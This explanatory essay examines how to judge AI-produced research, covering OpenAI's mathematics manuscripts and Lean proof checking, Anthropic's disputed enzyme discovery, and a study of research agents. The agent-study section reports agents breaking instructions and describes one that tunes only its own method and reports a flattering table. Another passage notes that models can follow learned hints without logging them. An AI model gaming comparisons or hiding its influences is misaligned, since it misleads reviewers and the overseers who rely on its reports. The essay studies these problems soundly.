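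PPIC's guidelines are close to a workable compromise because they require disclosure when people can't independently verify the content. But they focus on errors in what a model produces. PPIC staff may use AI for literature reviews, and if they check every fact and citation, they don't have to tell readers that a model chose the studies. As with the housing ministry's report, these checks would not reveal a missing study, so the selection needs the same treatment as information collected from the web.

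Readers can judge a computer-checked proof without knowing how anyone found it, as long as they agree on what it proves. But the merit of a systematic review depends partly on what its authors left out. An editor who wants to judge the housing review on its merits would have to ask how many of the 4,400 excluded abstracts anyone had read.

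## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and Anthropic's enzyme claim

Mathematics is the best field for trying to judge a result without asking where it came from, because a computer can check a proof step by step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, many with computer-checked proofs. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that his group had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

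### What OpenAI disclosed

Most of the details behind OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, are in a public repository. The manuscripts form 372 "families", each with a main result and sometimes variants, consequences or alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

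Some of the claims are very large. One manuscript offers a proof that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all have a real part of at most 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that the real part is always exactly 1/2, but it would still be a major advance. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as writing that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

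| Information | What OpenAI released |
| --- | --- |
| Name of the model | Nothing |
| Prompts | Nothing |
| Computing time | An average per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| The model's reasoning | Abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Human part | Most results followed one fixed procedure. People edited the manuscript on the Riemann result for readability. |
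| Computer-checked proofs | About 42% of the main results |

Most journals' disclosure rules would have required at least the name of the tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI had helped to set up, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power they used. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the panel had confirmed the breakthroughs, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the panel stressed that its involvement did not validate them.

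OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but without the prompts, readers can't tell whether they contained only the problem or also suggested a strategy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's query about this. A model that picks its own questions may favour ones it can answer, which would make the collection a less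 impressive test but wouldn't affect whether the results are correct.

### Corrections and early assessments

OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that some of the results without computer-checked proofs could have problems. It withdrew three manuscripts a day after release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported on 8 October. A sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

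Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of how many manuscripts are wrong, since few people had had time to read them. Sutherland expects most to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he read cited other people's work better.

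The number of attempts also affects how much confidence an unchecked result deserves. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If OpenAI's screening let through all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, OpenAI would publish 300 right results and 74 wrong ones, so about 20% of the collection would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 300 problems out of only 600, the same screening would let through six wrong results, about 2% of the collection. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders make a realistic version of this estimate. The number of failed attempts does not affect how much confidence a computer-checked proof deserves.

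### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI used Lean, a programming language in which people can write both a theorem and its proof as code. The check works like this:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean, including all its assumptions. Every term must have an exact definition.
2. They write the proof, usually as short commands called tactics, such as "split this into two cases".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which every step rests on an assumption, a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem.
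4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the items it rests on.
5. The kernel accepts the proof only if it ends in exactly the statement from step 1.

Suppose a proof has established that any number divisible by 4 is even, and that 12 is divisible by 4. To check the conclusion that 12 is even, the kernel puts 12 into the rule and compares the rule's condition with the second fact. They match, so it accepts the step. If the second fact were that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel would reject the step, even though 12 is even.

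Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even the tactics, because the kernel checks what they produce. A sign error that broke an argument would make step 4 fail.

An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally but warns that something is missing. OpenAI had released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August, and Quartz (2026) reported that these contained no `sorry`. A careful reader would also have Lean list the axioms, since an author could instead assume a missing step as an axiom.

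### A theorem that Lean accepts and nobody should want

The kernel can't tell whether the statement in step 1 is the one the author describes in English. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a Lean "proof" of it:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : n % 2 = 2) :
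    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The first line introduces a whole number n and two assumptions about it. The second states that there are primes p and q that add up to n. The assumption labelled `even` mistakenly has `n % 2 = 2` instead of `n % 2 = 0`. The expression `n % 2` means the remainder when n is divided by 2, which is 0 for an even number and can never be 2.

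No number satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem applies to no number. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The command `exfalso` makes a contradiction the goal, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, finds one in the assumptions. The kernel accepts the proof, with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms. Correcting the 2 to 0 makes the proof fail.

A reader could catch this by trying to name one number that meets the assumptions. But an assumption can also be too strong without being impossible. If the theorem had stated the even-number condition correctly but also assumed `n < 100`, 48 numbers would qualify, and anyone could check them by hand. The theorem would be true, but it would not bring the conjecture any closer to a proof.

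In this example, a reader has only one line to compare with the English. A research result may depend on a long chain of definitions, any of which could differ slightly from the standard one. The people who run Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems therefore review new problems carefully before accepting them, but leave the checking of solutions to software. For the 42% of OpenAI's main results that have Lean proofs, people likewise need to review only the statements and definitions, which is far less work than checking every step.

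### Why a theorem holds, and where its ideas came from

A computer can also confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Mathematicians have had this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Few people doubt the theorem, but the proof contains no short explanation of why four colours are enough.

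OpenAI's manuscripts raise this problem on a much larger scale. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence, because someone would have to check it as carefully as the manuscript.

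Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports a fear that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them. A trace of the model's internal computation would probably not help them much, because they need the idea behind the proof. A good exposition could supply that idea even if the model found the proof in an entirely different way. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and money for workshops on the major results.

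Lean doesn't check citations either. Experts who read the August results found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had initially claimed that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. This doesn't make the theorems any less true, but it gave readers a false impression of how much the model had contributed and how much came from other people.

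### Two accounts of the enzyme discovery

Anthropic announced its discovery on 23 September. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, then narrowed these down to 3,500 and finally to 20.

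One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One gene encoded a reverse transcriptase and the other an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

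Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group already knew about the system. His account and Anthropic's appear in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

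| Question | Anthropic | Mestre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who found the system? | Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists | His group found the enzymes in 2022 and the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. |
| Had anyone published it? | Not as far as the company knows | His group has not yet published. |
| Where did the evidence come from? | The agents found data from a 2022 experiment themselves. | His group had already analysed the same data. |
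| Had Claude seen his work? | Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and the biology team has no access to them. | He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript, and worries that Anthropic used them for training. |

Mestre's and Anthropic's accounts are mostly compatible. Mestre may have found the system first, and Claude may have found it again without his help. His point about the shared data makes this more likely, since two groups that search the same data can find the same thing. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Stanford team also independently described a comparable but distinct system. The accounts conflict only if Mestre's drafts reached the model, which he raises as a possibility and Anthropic denies.

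### Why a laboratory cannot settle the dispute

Much of the biology is still uncertain. Nobody knows what ART does, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Suppose that further experiments show that it can edit genes. This would make the discovery more valuable, but it would provide no evidence about whether Claude had drawn on Mestre's work. In terms of probability,

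odds after the experiment = odds before × P(result | Claude worked independently) / P(result | Claude drew on Mestre's drafts)

The enzyme behaves the same way however anyone found it. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and the odds stay where they were.

The evidence has to come from records instead. An independent auditor could search Claude's training data for passages from Mestre's drafts, if Anthropic granted access and Mestre supplied the drafts. The prompts would show whether Anthropic's scientists had steered the agents towards this family of enzymes, and the logs would show which data the agents opened. But a model could follow a hint it had learned in training without mentioning it in the logs, as models in experiments have done with other influences.

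Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group found the RNA molecules. If the older model found the system too, that would be strong evidence that Claude didn't need his drafts. If it failed, that might be because it was less capable.

A similar dispute in mathematics shows that even a computer-checked proof can't establish whose ideas went into it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents reached the result in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

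These disputes affect how scientists work. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that people will stop sharing promising ideas. They would have a reason to keep sharing if a company could prove what information its model had and hadn't received.

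### Research questions with no decisive check

Many research questions can't be settled by a proof or a single experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, and had the original authors review what the agents wrote. The agents ran on general-purpose software, OpenClaw and Codex, which the team adapted only in ways that would suit AI research in general.

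The team published the reviews alongside the agents' code and run logs, so readers can compare the reasons for each rejection with what the agents did. The team also analyzed the logs and found that agents had violated instructions and repeatedly failed in similar ways. Readers might not be able to detect such problems from a finished paper. For example, an agent told to tune two methods equally might tune only the one it was proposing, then report a table in which that method performs better.

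Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail. Researchers may also judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, although they know better than anyone which shortcuts to look for.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried to rule out the problem that Mestre raised. They chose unpublished questions, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. This precaution is sensible, but it assumes that none of the authors' drafts had reached the model's training data. Many researchers now use AI to edit their papers, so the assumption depends on the kind of assurance that Anthropic gave Mestre.

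### Whether a verified result needs an account of its origin

Suppose a mathematician finds a memory stick in the street containing a theorem and a Lean proof, but no name. She can read the statement, look up the definitions, check the proof with Lean's kernel and accept the theorem. Her justification doesn't depend at all on how the proof was discovered, so knowing whether a person or a model wrote it would give her no further reason to believe the theorem.

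If the stick instead describes an enzyme, a biologist can order the DNA and test it. Before spending months on the tests, she would want to know how the author found the enzyme. In a search of 200,000 genes, a pattern that arises by chance once in every 100,000 would turn up about twice, so a striking pattern might be a coincidence. Once her own experiments have succeeded, the size of the search no longer matters.

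She would be in a much weaker position with a machine-learning paper of the kind the agents wrote. She could rerun the code, but she couldn't learn from the paper which comparisons the author had tried and dropped. Mo argues that in fields without proofs, records of an agent's work must do what proof does in mathematics. They can't quite do this, because a study can be completely logged and still be badly designed. But without the log, a reader may have no way of discovering the flaw.

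None of these readers could tell from the stick whether the result was new, whom to credit, or what AI can do. OpenAI and Anthropic also made claims about how their models produced the results. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt, and Anthropic said that Claude found the enzymes with only high-level direction. The justification for these claims is the provenance record. A journal could accept the Riemann result because its proof had been checked and its statement carefully reviewed, and still delete a sentence claiming that a single prompt had produced it.
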